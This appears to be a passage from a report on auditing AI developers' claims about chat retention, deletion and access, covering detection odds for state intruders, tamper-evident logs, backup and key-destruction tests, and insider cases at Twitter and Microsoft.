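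Ateniese and colleagues faced a similar problem with small, deliberate damage. If an attacker corrupts one block out of 10,000, a check of 460 blocks has less than a 5% chance of finding it, and an attacker who knows the audit plan can adapt to it. They addressed this by storing redundant data, so that the owner could rebuild the file after small losses. An attacker then had to damage many blocks to do lasting harm, and sampling would catch that. Secrecy has no equivalent remedy, because redundant data can't reverse the disclosure once someone has read a conversation.

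The auditor can improve the odds by guessing whom a state would target. If a list of 2,000 accounts belonging to officials, journalists and exiles includes 30 of the 40 victims, a random check of 300 accounts from the list has about a 99% chance of including at least one victim. The State Department had a similar advantage when it caught Storm-0558, because it was monitoring its own mailboxes and had strong reason to expect spies there.

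In a targeted check, the auditor may guess the wrong targets, and the list of likely targets would itself interest the state. A clean result also provides little evidence about users who are not on the list. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard on evidence for financial audits, likewise forbids auditors to project results from hand-picked items onto the whole population. An auditor concerned about both carelessness and spying needs a random sample of all the records and a separate, closer examination of the likely targets' records.

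For some questions, software can check every record, which removes the sampling problem. *Missing data as data* compares this to asking a city's residents about burglaries. If 99% report none, that is much stronger evidence than if 10% do, provided they are telling the truth. A full database scan likewise depends on the database returning accurate answers, and the company or an intruder may control those answers.

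### What a clean test does to a suspicion

A clean result should reassure an auditor only to the extent that the test would have found an intruder who was there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of this result if an intruder is present ÷ chance of this result if there is none)

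The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before the test, the auditor thinks there is a 20% probability that a criminal is inside the developer's systems, so the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The test would catch 90% of criminal intruders and, to keep the arithmetic simple, never raises a false alarm. A clean result therefore has a 10% chance if a criminal is present and a 100% chance if nobody is. The ratio of those chances is 0.1, so the odds after a clean result are 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, which is a probability of 0.025 / 1.025, or about 2.4%.

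Now suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has broken in, and the same test would catch only 30% of state intruders. If a state intruder is present, the test still has a 70% chance of coming back clean. A clean result therefore lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, or a probability of about 15%. Most of the auditor's suspicion remains, whereas a clean result almost eliminated it in the case of criminals.

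Repeating the test may not help, because an intruder who escaped it once will often escape it again for the same reason. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of catching an intruder, seven clean results would lower the probability that one is present to about 2%. But if the test always catches three out of ten methods that states use and never catches the other seven, the first clean result lowers the probability to 15%, and further clean results don't change it. The auditor would learn more from a different kind of test.

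If the test also raises a false alarm in 5% of systems that have no intruder, an alarm increases the probability of a state intruder from 20% to 60%, which is far from proof. An alarm refutes the developer's claim only if the auditor confirms a violation. Canary tokens, unique secrets that an auditor plants in the data, should rarely cause false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one.

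### Why nobody knows the detection rate for states

To measure how often a test catches state intruders, someone would have to count the intruders it missed, and those aren't in the records. Storm-0558, Salt Typhoon and the OPM intruders are publicly known because someone eventually found them, so a detection rate calculated from such cases would be too high.

A company can hire a red team, a group of specialists who stage attacks with its permission, and record how often its defences detect the attacks. The result measures how well the defences detect the methods that team used. A result from a team with OC3 resources would not show how well they detect an OC5 operation.

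A long period without a detected intrusion cannot fill the gap either. Geer (2015), in the USENIX column *The Denominator*, argues that the absence of a major internet attack so far does not make one less likely tomorrow, only more surprising when it comes. By Bayes' rule, such a period is weak evidence against espionage because it is expected both when a spy is reading mail unnoticed and when there is no spy. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds of espionage barely change.

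### The objection that the figures are spurious

If nobody knows the detection rate, and the starting probability is a judgement, then a result such as "2.4%" combines two guesses, although it looks like a measurement. Geer adds that modern systems are too complex for anyone to count the things that could go wrong, so there is no reliable denominator for a probability. Herley argues that no observation could show that a defensive measure was unnecessary, so ranking measures by importance means subjectively comparing assumptions.

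The objection is right about single figures. An auditor who said a developer's chats were "97.6% safe from intruders" would mislead the public. But auditors also have to decide how to spend a limited budget, and for that they can often use ranges wide enough to account for what they don't know.

Suppose an auditor can run only one more test for a state intruder. The auditor can either check another 300 random accounts or review every key and login that can open stored chats. The auditor estimates a 5% to 40% chance that a state intruder is present. If one is, the random check would catch it at most 1% of the time, and the key review would catch it between 10% and 50% of the time.

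| Test | Chance that it finds a state intruder | Probability of an intruder after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 more random accounts | At most 0.4% | Between 5% and 40%, almost unchanged |
| Review of all keys and logins | Between 0.5% and 20% | Between 2.6% and 37.5% |

These ranges are also illustrative, and after a clean key review the auditor still could not say whether an intruder was likely. The key review is still clearly the better test to choose, because it is at least ten times as likely to find the intruder, whatever the starting probability. A reader who disputes one of the ranges can change it and see whether the choice changes.

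This reply fails if the auditor has no grounds for any range narrower than 0 to 100%, because the arithmetic then cannot rank the tests, and the auditor should admit that. Where the auditor does have grounds, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics article about events that have not yet occurred, argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative". It warns that an upper bound chosen for safety can lead to bad decisions when people use it in later calculations. For example, the 1% bound from 300 clean samples is the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with the result. A regulator who treated it as the best estimate would expect 100,000 surviving chats where there may be none.

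### How easily someone could fake the evidence

The calculations so far assume that each test result is genuine. An auditor also has to consider whether it could have been falsified by a company that wants to pass the audit or an intruder who wants to stay hidden. The table lists evidence from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Evidence | What a dishonest company could do | What an intruder could do |
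|---|---|---|
| Statements by managers | Lie | Stay unnoticed, so that honest managers are wrong |
| Policies and other documents | Write rules that nobody follows | Ignore the rules |
| Screenshots | Edit the picture, or show a different system | Use a route that the screen does not display |
| Logs the company exports | Remove awkward entries before handing over the file | Delete entries before the export |
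| Logs the auditor collects directly | Move some activity to a system outside the audit | Change entries before the auditor's copy leaves the machine |
| Tests the auditor runs unannounced | Keep some systems out of scope | Avoid the particular thing the test looks for |

The order is not strict. For example, a policy with years of dated revisions may be harder to fake than a screenshot. The right-hand column matters more against a state, and there the first three kinds of evidence offer almost no protection, because an intruder can make them wrong without forging anything.

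Financial auditors use a similar ranking. Under *AS 1105*, evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and questioning staff is never enough on its own. The standard also warns that people may perform a procedure differently when they are watched, which is a good reason to test without notice. Staff who have three weeks' notice of an access review can fix problems beforehand, so the result is weak evidence of how they normally control access.

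AI audits rarely include regular unannounced inspections. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels for audits of AI developers, and only the highest includes such inspections. They thought that level might become feasible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Access logs are the main evidence for any claim about who has read the data. An ordinary log is a file to which a program adds a line for each event. Someone with administrator rights can delete the line that records their own visit, add false lines or switch the logging program off. Logs are therefore least reliable against the most dangerous intruders. The State Department could detect Storm-0558 from a log because the log still recorded the group's visits.

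A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. In the simplest design, each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Altering an old entry makes every later hash wrong. But anyone with administrator access could alter an entry and then recalculate all the hashes that follow, so the design also needs a secret that the intruder can't recover, or a copy of the hashes that the intruder can't reach.

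Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, use a secret that keeps changing:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a starting key.
2. The logging machine writes an entry and seals it with the current key, using a code that nobody can produce without that key.
3. It replaces the key with the key's hash and destroys the old one.
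4. The trusted machine, which still has the starting key, can later recalculate every key in order and check every seal.

An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 5,000 finds the key for entry 5,001 but can't work out the earlier keys, because running a hash backwards isn't feasible. The intruder therefore can't forge a replacement for any earlier entry. If the intruder deletes entries instead, the trusted machine will detect the gap the next time the two machines communicate.

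Cryptography protects only the log entries written before an intruder takes over the logging machine. Schneier and Kelsey point out that the machine will then write whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography can also reveal deletion but not prevent it. They note that a reliable, permanent connection to a trusted machine would avoid much of the problem, since the logging machine could send each entry there as soon as it was created. An intruder would then have to control both machines to rewrite the history.

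Anthropic promises only that reviewers cannot tamper with the log, and reviewers presumably have no administrator rights over the logging system. To test whether the log would withstand a state attacker, an auditor would have to ask which administrators could alter or stop it, whether a copy goes to a separate system, and whether the same stolen login would give access to both.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) considers a harder case, in which the organisation that keeps the log is dishonest. After each new entry, the organisation has to publish a signed hash that commits it to the contents of the entire log so far. An auditor can later demand proof that a particular entry is still present, and proof that today's log extends last month's without changing it. Arranging the hashes in a tree keeps these proofs small. For a log of 80 million events,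 the system could prove that an entry was present with about 3 kilobytes of data, while an ordinary hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

The scheme detects tampering only if people check the log. A company could show one version of the log to its auditor and another to a regulator, so they have to compare the hashes they were given. If the company knows that nobody will check a certain entry, it can alter that entry without being caught. Crosby and Wallach therefore require frequent audits and at least one auditor whom nobody can corrupt.

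No design of this kind can reveal an access that was never logged. An auditor can test for such gaps by creating known events, for instance by opening planted test conversations 300 times through different approved accounts, and checking that the log records each one. If all 300 appear, the 3/n rule puts the share of unlogged visits by those routes below about 1%. The result would not cover someone who copied the conversations from a backup disk or read them from a server's memory.

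## What counts as deleted, and how to check it

An auditor has to establish what the company means by "deleted" before searching for a deleted chat. The word can describe at least five states, and a chat may reach them weeks or years apart.

| Meaning of "deleted" | What may still exist |
|---|---|
| Hidden from the user | The whole record, which the application marks as deleted and stops displaying |
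| Removed from the live database | Backups, logs, exports and suppliers' copies |
| Expired from backups | Data derived from the chat, and copies outside the backup system |
| Unreadable because the company destroyed the key | Scrambled copies, readable again if someone kept the key or can break the encryption |
| Gone from everything derived from it | Copies that outsiders took earlier |

Derived data include summaries, safety scores, embeddings and trained models. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning so software can find similar passages. A person can't read the text from these numbers by eye, but they can still reveal what it was about.

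Anthropic sets a 30-day deadline for removing deleted Claude chats from its "back-end storage systems". An auditor would have to ask whether those systems include backups. If they do, the company has to remove the chats from both the live database and the backups within 30 days.

### Zero data retention

A company that never stores a prompt has nothing to delete. Anthropic's *API and data retention* limits the company's zero data retention promise to data "at rest", meaning in storage. Anthropic and OpenAI, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), also make exceptions.

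| What may remain under ZDR | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged content | Images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report | Flagged prompts and replies, for up to 2 years |
| Short-lived working data | Encrypted cache, up to 24 hours; audio replies, 1 hour; replies to background requests, about 10 minutes | Cache in memory until it expires; descriptions of output formats, up to 24 hours after last use |
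| Features outside ZDR | Uploaded files, batch jobs, saved conversations, hosted agents | Uploaded files, batch jobs (29 days), code-execution data (up to 30 days), most hosted agents |
| Data sent to other companies' tools | Those companies' own terms | Those companies' own terms |

A developer can delete text but keep its safety classifiers' results for that text. Anthropic keeps these results even under its zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements. OpenAI excludes "customer content" from its abuse logs but describes classifier results as metadata derived from that content, so an auditor should check whether those results remain. A result that links an account to a weapons query could interest a state even without the query itself.

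Customers can also send data that ZDR does not cover by accident. Anthropic warns them not to rely on its API to block features outside ZDR. If a bank's programmer sends 10,000 documents as a batch job, Anthropic normally accepts and stores the job, even though the bank has a ZDR agreement. The agreement also doesn't automatically extend to other organisations under the same account. An auditor should therefore check that the contract includes ZDR and test the features the customer uses.

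OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and let people read it. An auditor could ask how many customers have received such a notice.

ZDR can also mean that someone else stores the data. If a customer keeps the monitoring data in its own cloud account under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, auditors could correctly find no copy at Anthropic while a state stole one from the customer's account.

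### Leaving no trace

In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) gave the first precise general definition of successful deletion. They compare a real case, in which a user sends data to a company and later asks the company to delete it, with an ideal case, in which the user never contacts the company. Everyone else, whom they call the environment, may interact with the company in both cases.

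Deletion succeeds if these two pairs are the same, or nearly so:

(company's memory, what everyone else has seen) in the real version ≈ (company's memory, what everyone else has seen) in the ideal version

Programs make random choices, so the comparison is between probability distributions. Suppose the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event differ by at most ε. An examiner who started with even odds and saw the company's whole memory and everything outsiders had seen could then tell which version had happened with probability at most 1/2 + ε/2, which is no better than guessing when ε is zero.

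Small traces are enough to break the rule. If a server numbers its chats 1001, 1002 and 1003 and then erases 1002, the gap shows that a chat existed. Garg and colleagues give a similar example: files sit side by side in memory, and the space left by a deleted file reveals its size. The remedy is a history-independent data structure, whose layout depends only on its current contents, not on the order in which items were added and deleted.

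Under the definition, a company must also erase or correct whatever it computed from the user's data, and it fails if it has passed the data to an outsider who keeps them. Garg and colleagues offer a weaker version for companies that share data but forward deletion requests to the recipients.

Ordinary chatbots fail the strict test in several ways. Anthropic keeps safety scores, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories, and outside reviewers may remember what they read. A model trained on the chat usually fails too, because some models memorise parts of their training data. The exception is a model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the result. The company could leave that model unchanged, provided that not too much of its training data has to be deleted. Even a ZDR service fails if it sends an invoice for a request, because in the ideal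 version the request was never made.

Deletion sometimes fails because of something the user did. A user might paste a chatbot's summary of their diagnosis into a second chat and then delete only the first, and the company can't be expected to trace the connection. Garg and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the user requests deletion of everything they sent and passes none of it to anyone else.

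In *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, Godin and Lamontagne (2022) object that the definition combines deletion with privacy, because it requires that no outsider can tell whether the deleted data ever existed. Their alternative definition drops that requirement, so more kinds of service can comply, and history-independent storage is enough to do so. They also show that the two definitions become equivalent once a strong privacy requirement is added to theirs.

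Under the strict definition, the log that helps an auditor check deletion is itself a trace, because an entry such as "user 381 deleted a chat on 3 May" would not exist if user 381 had never sent the chat. A company can keep the log for a fixed time and name it as an exception in its retention claim. The definition is therefore more useful for listing remaining traces than as a pass-or-fail test. The auditor identifies how the company's memory differs from the ideal version, then checks whether the company disclosed each difference in its claim.

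### The order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025 a US federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chat data that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Within days, the court refused OpenAI's request to reconsider or narrow the order, according to the law firm Duane Morris's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

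The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without ZDR, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. ZDR customers were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their text. In August the judge approved a plan for OpenAI to sample chats that users had marked for deletion, according to MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025).

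The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement filed on 9 October, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). What happened to a deleted chat depended on its date and place:

- OpenAI would normally have erased a chat that a user in Chicago deleted on 1 June 2025 by about 1 July. The order stopped that, and the October agreement required OpenAI to go on keeping the chat.
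- The agreement did not require OpenAI to go on keeping an identical chat from Paris, because it exempted requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.
- A chat deleted on 1 October 2025 was subject to the usual 30 days again, unless it came from an account associated with one of about 90 website domains that the publishers had listed.

The Chicago user's chat no longer appeared on screen, but it still existed. OpenAI's retention claim was still true because it makes an exception for legal obligations. An auditor who tested only whether the claim was true would have passed the company, even though the user would have been wrong to think the chat was gone.

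The order also created a new target for state adversaries. OpenAI put the preserved data in a separate system and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. Because the system held chats that users had tried to delete, a state might have found it more useful than a random sample of conversations. A map of OpenAI's data stores made in April 2025, before the order, would not have shown this system.

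### Memories, safety reviews and staff files

A chatbot can keep a fact in memory after the conversation ends, and a user may have to delete several things to remove it. According to OpenAI's help pages, as quoted by Rojas, to make ChatGPT forget a fact completely, a user must delete it from past and archived chats, files and the memory summary, and disconnect any app that contains it. If the user deletes the memory but leaves the old chat, ChatGPT may extract the fact again when the user turns memory back on. An auditor who searched the day after the deletion would find nothing, but the same search a month later might find the fact. The company therefore needs to state in its retention claim whether it may rebuild a deleted item from other data.

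Safety review raises a different problem because an automated flag is enough to let Anthropic keep a chat. Anthropic could therefore keep a novelist's chat about a poisoning as long as a real poisoner's. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless chat in 1,000, a service with 50 million harmless chats a day would flag 50,000 of them (both figures are illustrative). An auditor could ask what share of flagged chats reviewers later cleared, and whether the company deletes those early.

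For staff files, the law often sets a minimum retention period and leaves the maximum to the employer. US employers must keep Form I-9, their record of the identity and work documents they checked, until three years after hiring or one year after the job ends, whichever is later. For an engineer who joined on 1 March 2024 and left on 1 June 2026, that date is 1 June 2027. If an auditor found the form still on file in 2035, that would not violate the I-9 rule. The company could close this gap by setting its own limit, such as destroying each form within 30 days of the date when the law allows it.

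### Why an inspection cannot prove that no copy exists

Garg and colleagues assume that the company is honest and wants to know whether its own systems work. They do not try to show how it could prove deletion to a user. They write that proof to outsiders is impossible in general because a malicious company "could always make additional secret copies".

The argument depends on three premises. Anyone who can read ordinary digital data can copy it exactly without changing the original. The copy can be kept somewhere the auditor does not look. And the company's systems can return the same results whether or not the copy exists. If all three hold, every result the auditor could obtain is as likely with a hidden copy as without one, so the inspection gives no evidence about whether one exists.

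Even if a court let inspectors into every building and onto every machine the company owns, they could miss a copy of a chat. The search would rule out many hiding places, but a chat fits easily on a phone, and a foreign intelligence service would keep its copy in its own country. Monitoring the company's outgoing traffic would not reveal copies that left before the monitoring began.

A more practical objection is that companies rarely have a reason to keep secret copies, and employees who knew of one might talk. These are good reasons to think most deletions are genuine, but they do not apply to an intruder's copy, because employees may not know it exists.

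The argument does not apply to data the company could never read, but few chats qualify, because an ordinary model server has to read a message to answer it.

Quantum states are an exception to the first premise, since nobody can perfectly copy an unknown one. Garg and colleagues cite research on certified deletion that uses this fact. That research doesn't help with a chatbot, because users type ordinary text that the server has to read.

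### Erasing a device of known size

The other exception that Garg and colleagues mention applies to a device whose storage capacity the auditor knows. In 2010 Perito and Tsudik proposed such a proof of secure erasure for small embedded devices. A simple version works as follows:

1. The auditor cuts the device off from all other machines.
2. The auditor sends enough random data to fill its entire memory.
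3. The device sends the random data back.
4. The auditor checks that every bit matches.

Random data can't be compressed, so a device filled with it has no room for anything else. If the device secretly keeps k bits of old data, it has to guess at least k bits of the random data when asked to return it, and the chance of guessing correctly is at most 1 in 2ᵏ. Keeping just 16 bytes (128 bits) would leave it with practically no chance of passing the check.

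The proof fails if the device has more memory than the auditor thinks. Solid-state drives, for example, contain spare storage that they do not report to the computer. The test also can't rule out that the device sent its contents elsewhere beforehand. Because the test erases everything on the device, a company that wanted to delete one chat would first have to move all the others to another machine, and it could copy the deleted chat there too.

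A cloud data centre meets none of the conditions, because its operators add drives all the time and its machines must be connected to work. The method could still help when a company retires a single device, such as a simple controller or key-storage hardware with a fixed memory.

### Checks from inside the company

An auditor with access to the company's systems can look for the copies that ordinary mistakes leave behind. The auditor should first map every place where user data go. Engineers' diagrams show where data should go, so the auditor should compare them with something the engineers did not write, such as the cloud provider's bills. If the bills show 40 petabytes of storage and the map accounts for only 36, the auditor should ask what the other 4 contain.

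Some data stores are easy to overlook because they have separate retention terms. Anthropic offers business customers' compliance teams a feed of their staff's activity and keeps its data for six years. It also stores transcripts of some sessions that ran on employees' own computers, again for six years unless the customer has chosen a shorter period or has zero data retention (ZDR) in effect. An auditor who checked only the main chat database would miss both. Even a careful data map will omit screenshots on engineers' laptops and any server that an intruder controls.

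Next, the auditor creates marked records, which contain phrases that appear nowhere else, and submits them through ordinary accounts that the company can't recognise as the auditor's. Different programs may handle a chat deleted by its user, a closed account, an expired API log and a flagged message, so each needs its own marked records. For staff data, the auditor can submit a job application for a test applicant and then withdraw it. Marked records only test what the company does after they are submitted, so they can't show whether it still has chats from three years ago.

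After the deadline, the auditor searches every mapped store for the phrases. The search should read the underlying storage directly, because an application may hide records that it has only marked as deleted. It should also cover some records that contain the phrases and have not been deleted. If it finds only 40 of 50 such records, it has missed one in five, so finding none of the deleted records is weaker evidence that they are gone.

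Searching at different times can reveal different failures. For a ZDR service, the auditor might search an hour after the request, again at 25 hours, when OpenAI's cache should have expired, and again after 31 days. The one-hour search may find permitted temporary copies, which would show that the auditor has found the right machines.

A phrase search also misses data that have changed form. If the marked chat mentions an allergy to quinces, a memory might record it as "avoids certain fruit", so the auditor has to search for the meaning as well as the words. To search a store of embeddings, the auditor computes the embedding of the original text and looks for close matches. A cryptographic hash of the chat is harder to notice, but anyone who correctly guesses a short text can confirm the guess by hashing it. Finding a phrase inside a trained model takes different methods, including planting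 secrets and testing for them from outside.

### Restoring an old backup

Backups can make a retention claim false even when the company deletes chats from its live database on time. Suppose the company removes a chat from the live database d days after the user's request and keeps each backup for b days. The last backup to include the chat may date from just before its removal, so the chat can survive for up to d + b days after the request. If d is 7 and b is 30, the last copy could last until day 37, a week past a 30-day deadline. To meet that deadline, the company would have to destroy each backup within 23 days or make the chat in it unreadable by day 30.

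To check this, the auditor picks a backup without notice, has the company restore it on an isolated machine, and searches it for marked records that should be gone. The auditor then follows the company's normal recovery procedure to see whether deleted chats return to the live service. A well-designed procedure applies all deletion requests made since the backup before users can reach the restored data. This requires a list of past deletions, which is the kind of trace that the strict definition forbids.

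The test creates a new copy of data that people asked the company to destroy, so the auditor has to confirm that the company erases the restored copy afterwards. The test also covers only the chosen backup, and the company's backup list may omit other copies, such as a disk image that the cloud host made for its own purposes or an old tape in a warehouse.

### Destroying the key

In cryptographic erasure, the company encrypts each user's data with a separate key and stores only the encrypted form. When the user asks for deletion, the company destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those on old backup tapes.

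In a common design, the system encrypts each user's key with a master key that stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. If the company backs up the encrypted user keys, it can recover a deleted one for as long as the master key exists. If one key instead protects a million users' chats, the company can't destroy it to delete one person's chats without deleting everyone else's.

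Before the deadline, the auditor can save an encrypted marked record and the encrypted copy of its key. After the deadline, the auditor asks the security module to decrypt them. The request should fail, and the module's log should show when the company destroyed the key. Cloud key services often delay destruction so that customers can reverse a mistake, and that delay counts towards the deadline.

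A failed decryption shows that the tested module no longer has a usable key. A second module, a recovery copy in a safe or the memory of a running server might still hold one. The auditor should therefore review how the company created and backed up its keys, and watch the destruction when possible. Attackers can also steal a key without the owner learning how, as happened to Microsoft in the Storm-0558 intrusion. Destroying keys also doesn't remove readable copies of the data, such as an export that a support worker made before the deadline.

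If the customer holds the key, the company can't reverse the deletion on its own. OpenAI's plan for encrypted storage under customers' keys works this way, and OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the keys. Automated safety software still has to process the text, so an auditor should find out which programs can use the key and whether they leave readable copies.

### Encrypted copies that a state already has

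Destroying an encryption key can protect even a stolen backup, because the thief can't read the encrypted data without it. That protection lasts only as long as the encryption holds, so states have reason to collect data they can't yet read. NSA warned in *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) that attackers could take sensitive data now and decrypt them later with a quantum computer. By December 2026, the agency was saying that adversaries were already collecting encrypted communications (reported in DiMolfetta, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, 2026).

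Stored data and recorded internet traffic need separate treatment. The secrecy of a stolen backup depends on the cipher that encrypts the chats and on the method that protects the cipher's keys. A thief who also took the encrypted keys could read the chats by breaking only the key protection, even after the company had destroyed its own copies of the keys.

Internet traffic depends on a key exchange, in which two computers send each other public values and each calculates the same secret key. An eavesdropper sees the public values but shouldn't be able to work out the key from them. The computers normally discard the key when the session ends, but someone who recorded the session could calculate it later if they learned to solve the underlying mathematical problem. The company can't prevent that by deleting the chat or destroying the keys for its stored data, because someone else has the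 recording.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to mathematical weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography. These weaknesses "have always existed", so data that depend on the affected algorithms were already exposed, including recordings made years ago. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency.

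The December statement doesn't show that any state can read a particular stolen chat, and an auditor can't tell from it whether the weaknesses affect key exchange, stored data or something else. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported new attacks on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Neither attack affected systems in use, and the December statement doesn't link its findings to either attack.

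Auditors now have a specific reason not to treat every destroyed key as permanent protection. They should record which algorithms protected each store and connection, and when the company replaced them. They should also ask how quickly the company could replace its algorithms again, since Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect attacks to improve.

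Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and critical systems are due to finish earlier. The switch will protect new traffic but not traffic that a state has already recorded. If a state recorded a chat that a diplomat sent in November 2026 without post-quantum protection, and its contents will be sensitive for ten years, the older encryption has to remain unbroken until November 2036, even if the developer erased its own copy within a month.

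## What counts as restricted access, and how to check it

Until a company deletes a chat, the chat's secrecy depends on who can read it. That could mean three groups: those whom company policy allows to read it (permitted access), those who could read it by any route (effective access), and those who have read it (exercised access).

An engineer who can copy the chat database, but whose contract forbids it, has effective access without permitted access. Exercised access always falls within effective access, because anyone who has read the data must have been able to. If exercised access falls outside permitted access, someone has broken the company's rules.

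Most company claims, including OpenAI's for ChatGPT, are about permitted access. Anthropic's promise that no staff can read retained conversations by default is about effective access, and its promise to log every visit is about exercised access. A state adversary cares about effective access because it doesn't have to recruit an approved reader. It can instead recruit a colleague who has a less obvious route to the same data and is in debt or has family it can threaten.

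### Counting the people who could read a conversation

Suppose a developer has approved 12 people to read flagged conversations. An auditor finds three other groups who could get at them:

- 20 people can edit the list of approved readers, so any of them could add their own name.
- 60 people can deploy code to the service, which handles every conversation in readable form.
- 8 people run the backups, which contain the same conversations.

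That makes 100 entries. Suppose six people both edit the list and deploy code, and four others both deploy code and run backups. These ten are counted twice, so 90 different people have effective access. If each had an independent 0.5% chance per year (an illustrative figure) of passing data to a state or losing control of their login, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be about 6% for 12 people and 36% for 90.

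The company can reduce the count without dismissing anyone by requiring a second person to approve each change to the reader list and all new code. No list editor or engineer could then reach the conversations alone, so the count would fall to 20, made up of the 12 readers and 8 backup operators. The other 70 people could still cooperate, and 1,715 pairs among them have matching rights. But a state would have to recruit both members of a pair without either reporting it, or recruit one person whose colleague approves changes without reading them.

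The company can encrypt the backups and give the keys to a separate team of four people who have no access to the backup files. Reading a backup then requires someone from each team. The number of people who can read conversations on their own falls to 12, although the number involved in protecting them rises from 90 to 94.

Under time-limited access, each of the 12 approved readers gets access for a single case and loses it after, say, four hours. A reader with two such sessions a week can open conversations for 8 of the week's 168 hours.

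| Arrangement (each row adds to the one above) | People who can read conversations alone |
|---|---|
| Original permissions | 90 |
| Two-person approval for the reader list and new code | 20 |
| Separate team holds the backup keys | 12 |
| Two four-hour sessions a week for each reader | 12 over a week, but fewer than one at an average moment |

Time limits help if a thief holds a stolen login for one night, but they help less if the thief holds it for a month and can wait for the next session.

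The auditor also has to count each control's administrators. If three people outside these groups can switch off the approval rule, the count rises from 12 to 15. The example also leaves out everyone outside the company's staff, such as the cloud host's engineers or a group with a stolen signing key, as in the Storm-0558 intrusion.

### Twitter: an engineer who looked up dissidents

In 2019 US prosecutors charged Ali Alzabarah, a former Twitter engineer, with spying on users for Saudi Arabia. His job had been to keep the site running. Prosecutors said that between May and November 2015 he accessed data on more than 6,000 accounts, including at least 33 that Saudi police had asked Twitter about. The data included email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, which can show who is behind an anonymous account and roughly where they are. He flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, shortly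 after Twitter confronted him. Prosecutors said a colleague, Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent.

At the time, Twitter was already under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, final in 2011, that required an independent assessment of its security every two years for ten years. The settlement followed a 2009 breach in which hackers gained administrative control of the service. An engineer could still open thousands of users' records that he had no work reason to see. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Twitter learned of the problem from Western intelligence officials.

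The wide access may have continued after the case. In 2022 Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged that about half of the company's employees could reach live systems containing user data. Twitter disputed his account.

### Microsoft: engineers in China and escorts in America

The US Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive cloud data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. Microsoft employs engineers around the world, so it used "digital escorts" to meet the rule. Engineers in China sent commands to escorts in the United States, who had security clearances and entered the commands into the Pentagon's systems. The news organisation ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025, after it had run for nearly a decade. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts dealt with engineers in China hundreds of times a month. The contractor's job advertisement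 offered pay from $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred. One escort told the reporters, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

Microsoft said its global workers "have no direct access to customer data or customer systems". As in the technology companies' denials of 2013, much depends on the word "direct". If someone else runs an engineer's commands without understanding them, the engineer has much the same power as the person at the keyboard, except for whatever a later review catches. A former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the system argued that logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. ProPublica did not show that any of the engineers had spied, and it noted that this would be difficult to establish.

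Several checks had failed to reveal the arrangement. In 2016 Microsoft won authorization under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, in which companies choose and pay their own assessors. Microsoft chose Kratos. In February 2025 Microsoft sent the Pentagon's IT agency a 125-page security plan, which the agency accepted. ProPublica obtained a copy and found that it described escorts for "non-screened personnel" but never mentioned China or foreign engineers. Kratos said its work determines whether a company has documented its controls accurately, but did not say whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could be foreigners. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not mention escorts in its report on Storm-0558 either.

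Microsoft says it disclosed the practice. John Sherman, a former chief information officer at the Pentagon, said officials had failed to ask "the perfect question". An auditor can avoid this problem by asking an open question: in the past month, from which countries did anyone view a screen or send a command that someone else ran?

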